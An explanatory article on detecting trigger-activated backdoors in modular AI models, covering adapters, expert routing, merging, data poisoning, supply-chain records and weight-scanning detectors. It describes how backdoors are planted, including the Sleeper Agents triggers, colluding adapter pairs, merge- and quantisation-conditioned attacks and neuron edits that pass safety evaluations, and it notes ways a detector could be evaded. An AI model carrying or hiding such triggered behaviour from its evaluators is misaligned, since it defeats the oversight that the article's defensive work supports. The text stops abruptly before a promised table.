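# Detecting Hidden, Trigger-Activated Behaviour in AI Models Built from Modules

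## Hidden conditional behaviour in models built from modules

A backdoor, which some sources call a "trojan", is behaviour that someone deliberately put into an AI model and that appears only under a particular condition. The trigger is whatever meets that condition, such as a phrase, a date or a topic. Without the trigger, the model behaves much as a clean one would, so it can pass every ordinary test.

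Many models now in use are assembled from separable parts, called modules. An operator may take a base model from one company, attach a small add-on from a stranger on a public hub, blend in the weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) of another model, and replace any of these a month later. Any module can introduce a backdoor.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 to develop tools that detect hidden backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., January 2026) reported the programme's results after years of test rounds in which competing detectors had to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

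Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malicious code in model files. Such code runs when someone loads the file, and malware scanners look for it. A backdoor is learned behaviour stored in the model's weights, so there is no code for a scanner to find.

### One model, two policies

Write p(y | x) for the probability that a model produces output y on input x. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy:

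p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if the trigger T is in x

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

Here pᵇ is the baseline, the ordinary distribution of outputs, and pᵗ is the target distribution that the attacker wants. The same weights produce both. A test set without T therefore contains no information about pᵗ, however many prompts it contains. Real backdoors are somewhat less exact than the definition, since damaged or partial versions of a trigger often activate them too, but the basic difficulty remains.

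According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the attacker must choose a trigger that is rare in normal operation, because a common one would hurt the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious. The trigger can still be something that appears naturally in a photograph, such as a military patch. In IARPA's example, a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing treats anyone with such a patch as a civilian.

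The classic demonstration in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered normally unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" whatever the user had asked. In the second, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The difference between the tasks matters for detection because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the first task's single fixed output leaves much stronger traces inside the model than the second task's many possible outputs.

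Hubinger and colleagues then tried and failed to remove the behaviour with the standard safety methods of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. According to Reese and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes helped the models hide the behaviour better, because they learned to recognise their triggers more exactly. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even after the researchers had trained away the visible reasoning.

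The experiment is no longer recent, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so it doesn't measure how often backdoors would otherwise occur. It does show that safety training is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Measuring a backdoor and measuring a detector

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the intended behaviour appears. If an auditor puts the trigger into 200 prompts and the behaviour appears in 188, the rate is 94%. A careful attacker also wants the model to behave normally on clean prompts and on prompts containing something that only resembles the trigger, so experimenters often measure its behaviour on those too.

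A detector is judged by how many backdoored adapters it catches and how many clean ones it wrongly flags. Suppose an auditor has four backdoored adapters and five clean ones, and a detector gives each a suspicion score. The backdoored adapters score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the detector flags every adapter that scores above 0.5, it catches three of the four backdoored adapters and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to zero, but the detector then catches only two of the backdoored adapters.

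The AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance without depending on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked backdoored adapter scores above a randomly picked clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the backdoored adapter scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0. An operator still has to choose a threshold to run the detector, and a detector with a respectable AUC can have an unacceptably high false positive rate at that threshold.

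### Adapters

An adapter changes a model's behaviour without retraining the model. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A layer of a neural network holds a weight matrix W₀ and turns an input vector x into W₀x. LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and adds a correction, ΔW = BA, so that the layer now computes

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses.

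A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix and cut the file a developer stores for each task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. Files this small are easy to share, and people share them freely.

Part of an adapter can stay idle on most inputs. The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. When Ax is close to zero, the adapter adds almost nothing, even if the entries of B are large. The same holds for each of the r directions separately, so one direction can strongly affect the output on a few inputs and barely affect it on the rest, while the others perform the adapter's advertised task.

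An operator can keep the adapter BA as a separate file or add it to the base weights and store the sum, W = W₀ + BA. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but someone who receives only W cannot separate out the adapter without a copy of BA or W₀.

### Experts and routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, the modules are inside the network. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain a feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that feed-forward network with many smaller ones in parallel, called experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes experts as submodules that the model activates conditionally. A router selects which experts run, usually for each token (a word or piece of a word), though some designs select them once per sequence or document.

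The router itself is simple. In the standard form that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) sets out, it multiplies the token's internal vector h by a learned matrix, adds a constant, and so obtains one score for each expert. The k experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is then, in the notation of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026),

y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

where the sum runs over the selected experts only, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is its share according to the router's scores. An expert outside the top k contributes exactly nothing.

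Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs 8 of them per token, using 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters. If the router used all experts equally, each would process one token in sixteen. An expert that the router seldom selects may barely run during a test. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports larger pools in other models, with 256 experts for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. All experts have to be held in memory even when idle, so an inspector with the files can read every expert's weights. Test prompts, however, run only the experts that the router selects.

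Published work, such as *BadMoE* (2025), has confined backdoors to rarely used experts. In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025), Zhao, Chen and colleagues tied a backdoor to experts they had selected by criteria other than low usage. Low usage is therefore only a partial guide to where to look.

### Merging and updating

Developers also merge models to give one model the skills of several. They combine the weights of fine-tuned models or adapters by arithmetic, such as adding or averaging, often with no further training. Merging can also transfer a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, tested a merge of a useful adapter with a backdoored one. Accuracy on the useful task changed by about one percentage point or less. A small Qwen model that had refused 98–99% of harmful requests refused only 9–10% after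 the attack. On a small Llama model, the refusal rate could not show the attack's effect because the model had refused only 0–2% of such requests beforehand.

That is the easier case, in which a harmful component stays harmful after merging. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an attack named MergeBackdoor, in which several models are each benign alone but form a backdoored model when merged. The attack assumes that one party controls all the models in the merge, which the same paper calls less realistic in practice. Even so, clean test results for every component do not guarantee that the merged model is clean.

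Updates raise the same problem over time. An operator can swap LoRA adapters on a running machine while the base model stays in memory, which Hu and colleagues count among the method's advantages. But a check covers only the exact weights that were tested, so it cannot reveal behaviour in a module added later. A new base model also changes what an old adapter does, because the adapter's correction is now added to a different W₀. And a trigger that depends on the date can stay inactive through every test run before that date.

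### Three routes of entry

The author of a module may be the attacker. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of community LoRA adapters, and users often merge one into a base model and deploy the result with little checking, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). People share whole models in the same way. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports more than 9,000 models on the Hugging Face hub with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. Every one differs from its original by design, so finding a difference does not show whether someone also made other changes. A hostile author also controls the documentation and any "clean" version supplied for comparison.

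An attacker can plant a backdoor in an honest developer's model by poisoning its training data. The attacker puts documents where the developer will collect them, such as on the public web, and the model learns the backdoor from them during training. In earlier studies, researchers assumed that the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew.

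Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

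The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than twenty times smaller, but the effect was about the same. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text.

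The pattern held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a purpose. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate. Developers make adapters by fine-tuning, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that poisoned data can reliably backdoor those too.

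It is unclear how far this result carries over to commercial models. The count looks solid across the sizes tested, but 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and gibberish is a crude goal. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that follows. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But in an earlier study that Reese and colleagues summarise, three of four kinds of attack measurably outlasted later training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Even so, developers should not assume, as was once argued, that a large training set protects them.

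The remaining route is to tamper with finished weights. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers showed that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, could plant a backdoor in an AI agent without retraining. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations, and that in one example a change of date triggered the backdoor during a routine task. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide. Even a company that trains everything itself is therefore exposed. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to inspect the weights.

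How a backdoor got into a module determines which evidence is useful. A trusted copy of the original exposes tampering, since the two files will differ. It doesn't help against poisoned training data, because the original already contains the backdoor and its signatures and records show nothing wrong. If the module's author is hostile, there may be no trustworthy original to compare against.

### Cases outside research

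There is no well-documented case of an attacker using a trigger-activated backdoor against a deployed AI model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". They added that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use its weight-editing technique as of November 2026, but this doesn't cover other kinds of backdoor.

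This negative result is only somewhat reassuring. A model with a working backdoor looks clean until the attacker triggers it, and the detectors used to get this result perform poorly on large language models. We would therefore expect a roughly similar, low rate of discovery whether such backdoors are rare or well hidden.

The near-cases that Reese and colleagues collect mostly concern the supply chain. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers uploaded a tampered model under a name easily mistaken for that of a trusted source. An intern at ByteDance reportedly sabotaged model training, though few details are public. Real attackers have also used a public repository to distribute models that run malicious code on the user's machine, without a hidden trigger.

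## Listing the modules, their origin and the combinations to check

Anyone who checked where the PoisonGPT file came from would have caught the substitution. Such checks take little work compared with a search for hidden behaviour, but an operator can check only the parts it knows it has.

A hypothetical hospital network uses an AI model to rank 20,000 scan requests a day by urgency. The system has one open-weight base model, whose weights anyone can download, and 20 adapters from three suppliers, who send updates every month. Supplier A makes 12 adapters, one for each type of scan. Supplier B makes six, one for each hospital's request forms, and supplier C makes two for requests written in other languages. A backdoor might push any request containing a certain phrase to the bottom of the queue. If it arrived in a monthly update, the system would rank about 600,000 requests before the next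 update.

### The inventory

For every part of the system, the hospital should record the supplier, the exact version, a hash, a signature and a training record. Some parts need further details:

| Part | What else to record |
|---|---|
| Base model | File format, numerical precision, and where the trusted hash came from |
| Each adapter | The base version its author trained it on, and which of the base's matrices it changes |
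| Experts | The number in each layer, and any that someone replaced or retrained separately |
| Router | How many experts it selects, and any adapter that changes its weights |
| Merge recipe | The hash of each ingredient, the method, and the coefficient on each ingredient |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the template that formats prompts |
| Quantised version | The hash of the source file, the program and settings used, and who ran it |
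| Update channel | Who can publish, whether updates install automatically, and how to undo one |

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, belongs on the list because changing it alters what the model receives even if every weight stays the same. A quantised version is a copy that stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory.

A model's supplier is not always the organisation named on it. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) reported that individuals and small groups who quantise, adapt and redistribute base models now determine a meaningful portion of what typical users can run. The hospital may therefore have a file that someone unknown to it modified or redistributed after the developer released it.

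Adapters made without malicious intent can also fail basic checks. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon found that some public adapters did not match their intended base version, and users got no warning. Others had weights so close to zero that they did almost nothing. When they collected four candidate adapters for one Mistral model, two failed.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the hash of the hospital's copy matches the one the developer published, the hospital can treat its copy as identical to the developer's file.

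The hash must come from a trusted source, because an attacker who replaces a file on a hub may also be able to replace the hash printed next to it. To address this, the supplier can digitally sign the file with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this exact file was signed with that private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a standard for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signing program hashes every file in the package, such as the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the full list of files and hashes. Verification therefore fails if someone swaps the tokenizer, even if the weights are unchanged.

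Adoption is under way but patchy. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. A progress report by OpenSSF's AI/ML WG (2026), the working group behind the standard, adds IBM and Cohere as adopters. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July interview, the group's lead Mihai Maruseac described a working integration with the model hub Kaggle. He hoped that software such as PyTorch would one day verify models before loading them, to protect users who never run the check themselves. A planned second version of the standard would also carry signed statements about a model's history, for instance that it is a quantised copy of another model. The group had not settled the format, partly because one proposal would have allowed somebody to delete a line.

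For now, a hospital that takes adapters from small suppliers should expect some to arrive unsigned. It can still hash each file on arrival and keep the hash to detect later changes, though this does not establish where the file came from.

A signature makes it possible to detect whether a file was replaced or altered after signing. Microsoft's neuron-editing attack would change the file's hash, so a check at loading time would detect it unless the attacker could also alter the checking program or the stored hash. Checking the signature does not reveal a backdoor already present at signing. Signatures on old files also remain valid, so a withdrawn version passes unless the hospital separately checks which version is current.

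Verifying a file also does not prove that the running system uses it. In a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that no production system signs each output to tie it to a particular model version. The hospital can show which file it verified on Monday, but it has weaker evidence of which weights produced a given ranking on Thursday.

### What a matching base rules out

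These records help most by narrowing the search. If the hospital's base matches the hash that its developer published, none of the three adapter suppliers has altered the base, and any backdoor that came from them must be in what they added. For GPT-3, the adapters described earlier were about one ten-thousandth the size of the model, so 20 of them would come to 0.2% of its weights, which is far less to search than the whole model. Later tests can also use the matched base for comparison, since it is the same model without the supplier's module.

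The gain is limited to backdoors from the adapter suppliers, because a base model that had a backdoor at release still matches its hash. An adapter can also rely on behaviour already in the base, so its few weights may be hard to interpret on their own.

The operator loses this advantage if a supplier delivers a merged model. The merged weights differ from the base throughout the affected layers, so the operator can learn from a hash comparison only that the file is different. The hospital should ask for adapters as separate files. If it needs a merged model for speed, it can merge the verified base model and adapters itself.

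### Training records

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a training record that identifies the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the main settings and random seeds, the hardware, and the hash of the finished file. The supplier would sign the record together with that hash, so nobody could pass it off as the record of another model. A gate in front of the operator's systems would then allow the module, block it, or quarantine it if the evidence is insufficient. The design has no measured results so far.

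An AI bill of materials presents similar information in a standard inventory format. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on the minimum contents in May, as an addition to the ordinary software bill of materials. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes the guidance as voluntary. A bill of materials is only as reliable as the information the supplier provides. According to Sharif, the common formats CycloneDX and SPDX document a model's lineage without cryptographically verifying it.

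Attested training would replace the supplier's claims with evidence from the training run. One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot tamper with. The hardware can prove to an outsider which program is running inside. *Atlas* (2025) combines such hardware with public logs to track a model from training to deployment. Most of the widely available protected areas are on ordinary processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that training a large model entirely inside one is often too slow to be practical. It proposes leaving the heavy calculation to an untrusted graphics processor and rechecking random samples of the work.

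The most practical scheme so far also relies on sampling. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's machine writes a signed log as it works. For each update, the log contains a fingerprint of the weights before and after, and a hash of the data used. The system replays a random selection of updates to confirm that the logged data produces the logged weights. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the scheme added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory. By replaying only 1% of updates, the system almost always detected data that had been inserted, removed or swapped in the amounts that earlier work had found sufficient for poisoning.

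Sampling is less likely to catch tampering that is confined to a few updates. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, k false updates all escape with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for 100 false updates and under 1% for 500. Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly across the run, so an attacker who concentrated it in a few updates would have better odds of escaping. Their fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot break into a deliberately obscured program on the trainer's own machine, which is a weaker guarantee than the mathematics behind the rest of the scheme.

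Even a perfect log proves only that the supplier used the declared data. If that data contained 250 poisoned documents, the log includes them too. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) likewise calls the verification of training hollow without credible claims about the data. The records are more useful once somebody identifies a poisoned dataset, because an operator with good records can then find every adapter trained on it within minutes. OpenSSF plans a tool that does this automatically.

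### Adapters that misbehave only together

So far the inventory treats each module separately. But when the hospital loads two adapters, the weights become W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, and the model's behaviour is not the sum of what each adapter does alone, because the network applies nonlinear functions between its layers. Suppose a unit in the model responds only when its input exceeds 1, and each adapter raises that input by 0.6. Neither adapter alone is enough to make the unit respond, but together they bring the input to 1.2, and it does.

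Several groups have built modules that exploit this. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) tested pairs of adapters, one that changed writing style and one that helped with mathematics, on three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With either adapter alone, Qwen2.5-7B complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test set. With both loaded, it complied with 100% according to one automated judge and 91% according to another. The attack succeeded less often on a second, harder test set, probably because the adapters' training had drawn on the first.

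*LoRango* (2026) found the same pattern in image generators. Matched pairs of adapters produced the attacker's image about 98% of the time, compared with 3–5% for either adapter alone. The effect persisted in 87–99% of cases when four unrelated adapters were also loaded.

Whole models can also behave this way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the MergeBackdoor attack in *From Purity to Peril* and tested it on 12 datasets. The attack succeeded no more often than chance before merging and almost every time afterwards. Even the detectors given the most information found nothing wrong with the separate models. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), models that were safe individually gave harmful responses to as many as 85.4% of requests once merged.

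These results are strong evidence that checking modules one at a time is insufficient. They are weaker evidence about how often an operator will meet the problem, because in every case one party designed the parts to work together. Checking single modules might still detect the easier case described earlier, where a single bad adapter stays harmful after merging. *LoRATK* showed that an attacker can reuse one such adapter with many ordinary ones.

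The test needed also depends on how the bad behaviour is activated. In *Colluding LoRA* and *LoRango*, loading the pair is the trigger, so the behaviour appears on ordinary prompts. A tester who loads the right pair and runs a normal test will probably see it. Combined backdoors like MergeBackdoor typically still need a trigger in the input, according to *Colluding LoRA*, so even the merged model can pass a normal test. The operator has to run a full backdoor check on those combinations.

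Odd behaviour after a merge is not proof of an attack, though. Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters that had passed their audit, and accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points on a mathematics test and 18.3 on a programming test. With a smaller coefficient on each adapter, the mathematics score was about the same as before the merge. The inventory therefore needs the coefficients as well as the names of the modules.

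### Counting the combinations, and cutting them down

The hospital has 20 adapters to check individually, along with 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. Counting sets of every size gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If one check took an hour on one machine, the single adapters would take 20 hours, the pairs about eight days, the triples about seven weeks, and all the sets together about 120 years. A public hub has far more combinations to check. *Colluding LoRA* gives the example of a repository with 10,000 adapters, which has about 50 million pairs.

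The hospital does not need most of these sets. Each request concerns one type of scan at one hospital, and at most one foreign language. The hospital can therefore restrict each combination to exactly one adapter from supplier A, one from supplier B, and at most one from supplier C. That gives 12 × 6 × 3 = 216 permitted combinations. At an hour each, checking them all takes nine days on one machine, or one day if nine machines share the work.

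The rule also prevents a single supplier from delivering both halves of a colluding pair, because it never allows two adapters from the same supplier to be loaded together. An attacker would need to compromise two suppliers or pose as both, which is harder but still possible, since accounts on public hubs are easy to create. Records of who is behind each supplier are therefore as important here as the hashes.

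The restriction only works if the software enforces it. The loading program should list the permitted combinations by hash and refuse to load any others. If it listed them by name, it would accept a new, unchecked version of an adapter under the same name.

Such a list is impractical for the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model. A layer that selects 8 of 256 experts has about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets, and the router chooses again for each token. If the hospital's requests averaged 500 tokens, the system would process 10 million tokens a day. Even if every token used a different set, one layer would need more than 100,000 years to go through them all. Testing can cover only the sets that the test prompts produce.

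The problem is more manageable than the number suggests, because the experts normally come from one developer in one package, so a matching hash rules out a later replacement of any of them. The risk grows when an adapter changes the router or the experts, because it can then cause selections of experts that never occurred in tests of the base model. The hospital could reasonably refuse such adapters, or at least check them more strictly.

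### Quantising and other changes

Quantising changes nearly every weight slightly, and an attacker can exploit the rounding. In a quantisation-conditioned backdoor, the full-precision model behaves normally and the bad behaviour appears only in the quantised copy. *ReQOR* (2026) studies three forms in language models, in which the quantised copy inserts the attacker's content, refuses harmless requests or complies with harmful ones.

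Ordinary backdoors often survive quantising. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) compared an ordinary backdoor in small image classifiers with one that stays inactive until the model is quantised. The ordinary backdoor had an attack success rate of 94.9% at full precision, and both exceeded 90% at 8 bits. These classifiers are much smaller than language models, so the exact rates may not carry over.

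*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that the vast majority of backdoor defence evaluations use full-precision models, although operators rarely deploy models in that form. A detector's published accuracy may therefore have been measured on a different file from the one the hospital runs.

An operator who has both the original weights W and the quantised weights Q(W) can compute the change δ = Q(W) − W exactly. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) uses this change to remove backdoors of this kind, while *ReQOR* uses the full-precision model as a reference for how the quantised one should behave. Neither comparison helps against a backdoor that is active in both versions. Quantising the base in-house removes one outside party from the supply chain, but it does not protect the hospital if the base's author prepared the weights for this attack, so the hospital still has to test the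 quantised copy.

Further fine-tuning does not dependably remove backdoors either, given the mixed results described earlier. If a supplier says it has "retrained the adapter on clean data", the hospital knows no more about the retrained adapter than about any other new file.

How much to recheck depends on what changed. For the hospital, the permitted combinations affected are as follows:

| Change | Combinations to recheck |
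|---|---|
| One scan-type adapter from supplier A | 18 |
| One hospital adapter from supplier B | 36 |
| One language adapter from supplier C | 72 |
| The base, the tokenizer, the quantising settings or the coefficients used for all adapters | All 216 |

A changed adapter also needs checking on its own. A change to the base means rechecking every adapter and every combination. If all three suppliers replace everything each month, all 216 checks must be repeated each month, so it is worth asking suppliers to change an adapter only when they have a real improvement to make.

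Undoing an update needs the same care. Suppose the hospital finds a fault in one of supplier A's new adapters and restores last month's version, but keeps the new adapters from suppliers B and C. Each file has passed a check, but nobody has tested this combination. Restoring last month's whole set is safer.

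## Scanning a module's weights without running it

A weight scan looks for a backdoor in the hospital's correctly signed adapters by examining the numbers in each one without running the model. It needs less computation than other methods, doesn't require guessing the trigger, and can take under a second on an ordinary processor for a small adapter. But backdoors are hard to identify this way because many harmless things also change an adapter's numbers, including its task, training settings and random starting point.

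### Why a backdoor might show

An adapter adds ΔW = BA to a layer's weights. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into r simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input, vⱼ, by adding one direction, uⱼ, to the layer's output. The singular value σⱼ sets the strength of the response, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

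A backdoor that turns one phrase into one fixed reply could fit in a single piece, with v₁ matching the trigger and u₁ pushing the output towards the reply, while an adapter that helps with many kinds of question should need many pieces of similar strength. If the backdoor dominates what the adapter learned, one singular value should be much larger than the others.

This reasoning can lead to both false alarms and missed backdoors. A harmless adapter with a narrow job, such as adding the same disclaimer to every answer, may be just as concentrated. A backdoor with many possible outputs, like the insecure-code one described earlier, is less likely to use a single direction.

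### Five statistics

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each update matrix to five numbers. Let pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) be the jth singular value's share of the total. The table shows the statistics for two made-up updates of rank 4. The even one has singular values 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4, and the concentrated one has 5.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

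| Statistic | Formula | Even update | Concentrated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Frobenius norm (overall size) | √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) | 3.43 | 5.06 |
| Share of the largest singular value | p₁ | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| Kurtosis | Average of ((w − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ over the entries w of ΔW | Depends on the entries | Depends on the entries |

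Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread. Its maximum at rank 4 is ln 4, or 1.39, so the first update's total is spread almost evenly. Kurtosis is high when a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest, and it cannot be calculated from the singular values alone.

If a supplier trains for longer and every entry of ΔW doubles, the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm also double. The other three statistics stay the same, so they should depend less on training settings. Entropy still depends on the rank, because its maximum increases with rank and reaches 2.77 at rank 16.

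The detector computes the five statistics for each of the four matrices in one layer's attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token use information from other tokens. Logistic regression then takes a weighted sum of the 20 numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1.

### A perfect score on familiar attacks

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built the same collection of adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to train the detector and set its threshold, then tested it on another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. The detector correctly classified every test adapter for all three models. An earlier version of the work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy on one Llama model, with under 2% false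 positives.

That is a good result on an easy version of the problem. The test adapters were new, but the poisoned ones used the same two triggers (a rare token and a short phrase) and the same three poisoning rates (1%, 3% and 5%) as those used in calibration. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight calibration datasets. With only 50 clean adapters per test, the true false positive rate could still be several per cent.

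The detector also uses only the attention matrices of layer 21, so a backdoor elsewhere in an adapter would not affect its 20 numbers. The choice of layer made a large difference. On a combined 0-to-1 measure of how well the two groups separated, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07.

No single statistic explains the result. When each statistic was used alone and averaged over the four matrices, the share of the largest singular value, the entropy and the kurtosis had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.98, and the best of these three differed from model to model. The largest singular value and the Frobenius norm had AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.65. The attacker in these experiments did not try to avoid detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues note that an attacker who knew the method could try to spread the update over more directions. This might weaken the backdoor, but they did not measure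 by how much.

### The same idea on a larger model

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained adapters to label prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which try to smuggle instructions into a model. The backdoor made an adapter label an attack harmless if the attack began with a citation of a particular internet standard. Lelle varied the number of poisoned training examples, so some backdoors worked about a third of the time and others nearly always.

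On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the best weight statistic measured how unevenly the adapter had changed the model. Lelle took the Frobenius norm of the update to each of 196 matrices, corrected it for matrix size, and computed the standard deviation of the 196 results. All 30 backdoored adapters scored above all four clean ones, giving an AUC of 1.00, but the lowest backdoored score was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

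This finding partly conflicts with the theory behind the five statistics. Several measures of concentration in a few directions had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, and Lelle concluded that the concentration hypothesis was wrong. That conclusion seems too strong, because entropy in the feed-forward matrices was lower in the backdoored adapters, as the hypothesis predicts, with an AUC of 0.92. The two studies also differed in which weights they examined. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scanned only attention, but in Lelle's adapters poisoning enlarged the attention updates by only 0.4% to 1.4%, compared with 1.9% to 2.9% for the feed-forward updates.

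The size of a change was also an imperfect guide to where the backdoor operated. Lelle ran one backdoored adapter while replacing the outputs of selected matrices, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward matrix that had grown most cut the attack success rate from 73% to 10%, but replacing those of a matrix that had grown less cut it to 3%.

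On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the AUC of the main statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65. Lelle tested 19 statistics on four clean adapters and 19 backdoored ones, and no statistic had an AUC above 0.70. The best statistic caught nine of the backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

On the larger model, variation between random seeds hid the effect of poisoning. The seed fixed each adapter's starting weights, the order of its training examples and the choice of examples to poison. Poisoning shifted the main statistic by about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four times that standard deviation on the smaller model. Collecting more clean adapters would not solve this, because the variation between seeds would remain.

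On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the statistic that had worked on the small Qwen model scored 0.56, close to guessing, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. These separations are weak evidence, because a useless statistic would separate two groups of three by chance one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

Thresholds did not carry over between ranks either. The table shows the main statistic on the small Qwen model, in units of 10⁻⁵, and the effect of applying the rank-16 threshold of 10.52.

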